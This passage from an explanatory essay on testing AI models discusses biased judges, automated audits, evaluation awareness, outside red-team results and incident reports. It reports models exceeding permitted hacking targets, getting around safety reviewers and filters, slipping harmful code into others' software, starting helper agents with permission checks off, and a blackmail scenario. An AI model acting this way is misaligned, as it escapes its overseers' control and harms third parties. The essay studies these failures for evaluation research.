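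Swapping half the labels is an extreme case, and it did reduce accuracy on correctly labelled pairs to chance. Smaller faults are easier to miss, since swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of two preference models, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers, while accuracy still looked acceptable. Wu's final grader was itself a model, so the experiment measures the loss relative to the original labels and not directly to people's judgment.

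One possible safeguard is to test the judge on pairs with known answers. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, did this before using a judge to train a small model to write more natural Chinese essays. The judge got all 16 known pairs right. Qian then ran the judge on each new pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where its verdicts agreed.

The pairs that Qian kept still contained a bias toward short essays, with the judge preferring the shorter essay in 68% of them. After training on 240 of these pairs, the model wrote essays with a median length of 75 characters when asked for about 300. Qian caught the problem with a length check. Adding a second training objective, which rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred essays, raised the median to 156, still below the original model's 237. The repaired model won 77% of comparisons with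 the original, counting ties as half, but the same judge made those comparisons. Qian's remedy worked because length is easy to measure and the check had been planned in advance.

### What automated audits are good for

An automated audit goes further than a fixed list of questions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions with each model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenario descriptions. One model acts as an investigator. It writes the background instructions, plays the user, invents tool results, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. Another model scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 measures.

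Generated tests let a developer evaluate a model before release, when there is no deployment to sample from, and cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. If a model fails in one in 10,000 real conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the failure. An investigator that concentrates on the risky situation might find the failure within an hour.

Models can also write tests much faster than people can. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes more than 150 model-written tests from as early as 2022, and its tool Bloom now generates a set of tests for almost any trait a researcher describes. A failure in such a test is useful evidence even when the scenario is artificial, because it shows that the model can behave that way, as the blackmail scenario did for Claude Opus 4. Clean results are weaker evidence, for the reasons given in the coverage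 example.

Researchers can test the audits too. Anthropic's AuditBench consists of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, so they can measure an auditor's success rate. The benchmark can't measure how well auditors find behaviours that no researcher thought to plant.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a scenario that seems to match deployment exactly may mislead if the model can tell it is a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

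Recent models often remark that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this awareness, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

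Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a crude measure of its awareness. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. His *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two of Anthropic's measures of awareness pointed in opposite directions for that model. Remarks can also become more common for reasons other than greater awareness. They rose by about 30% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same online summary, Anthropic attributes this mostly to more refusals and to changes in how the model worded them.

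The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to determine. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. But it also says the effects on the model's behaviour have so far been modest.

A more direct method is to suppress the internal signals and repeat the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes doing this in 2025. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, says that misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of several per cent. Suppressing internal signals can also disturb a model in other ways, which may account for some of the rise.

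The dispute over Astra's best-known result shows how hard these cases are to interpret. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objected that the set-up was probably easy to recognise as a test, and that in at least half of the runs Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded.

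The objection has some force, but OpenAI says this reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, not about the planted target. Sol did sometimes reason about the trap, and at the highest reasoning setting it still attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

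Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model does something harmful only because it has correctly concluded that the situation isn't real. The UK government's AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own tests of Astra.

### What could serve as a second hospital

The closest equivalent to testing at Hospital B is evidence not influenced by the developer's own generators and judges. Other teams can supply some of it. The table compares OpenAI's results for Astra with those of the two outside organisations.

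| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access limit | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Took malicious actions outside a hacking exercise | UK AI Security Institute | not reported | 12% |

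Apollo's result supports OpenAI's conclusion that Astra behaves better than Sol. But the UK institute found a problem that the planted target had not revealed. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

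The outside team mainly contributed a situation that OpenAI's test didn't contain. The team's own test was still a simulation in which language models produced the results of Astra's actions. Two teams that use similar models can miss the same problems, so it helps if people supply the scenarios or take them from real events, as the institute did here.

Another option is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each continue from there. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The requests came from people, so the range of situations didn't depend on a synthetic data generator.

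The rest of the replay was less independent, because a language model simulated the tools and the monitor was also a model. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness barely changed the result. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer overall. OpenAI's employees are also not typical users, so for the public product, the replay is closer to a test on new patients at Hospital A.

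Developers could use human labels on a random sample of real conversations to check both the model and the judge, and to correct the judge's scores, much as Xia and colleagues corrected AI preference labels. The human labels need checking too. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and a second person's independent label would be a better check.

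Monitoring actual use can reveal behavior too rare to show up in a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, while doing ordinary work inside the company, occasionally worked around safety filters and very occasionally started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so even a perfectly representative sample of 2,300 responses would probably contain none.

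Incidents are the least artificial evidence, because nobody designed them as tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Such a list can't provide a failure rate, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar tasks went well. But it can show kinds of failure that a generator might not produce.

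Developers can turn those failures into new tests. OpenAI built the planted-target test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier models were attempting the same kind of hacking exercise. OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match the test. If it had, a good score would have meant less, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail.

No published account seems to link any of the 19 incidents to synthetic data. The incidents show that agents misbehaved in deployment, but not that generated training data caused it or that generated tests hid it. To find out, OpenAI would have to search its training data and tests from before each incident for similar situations, and publish the results.
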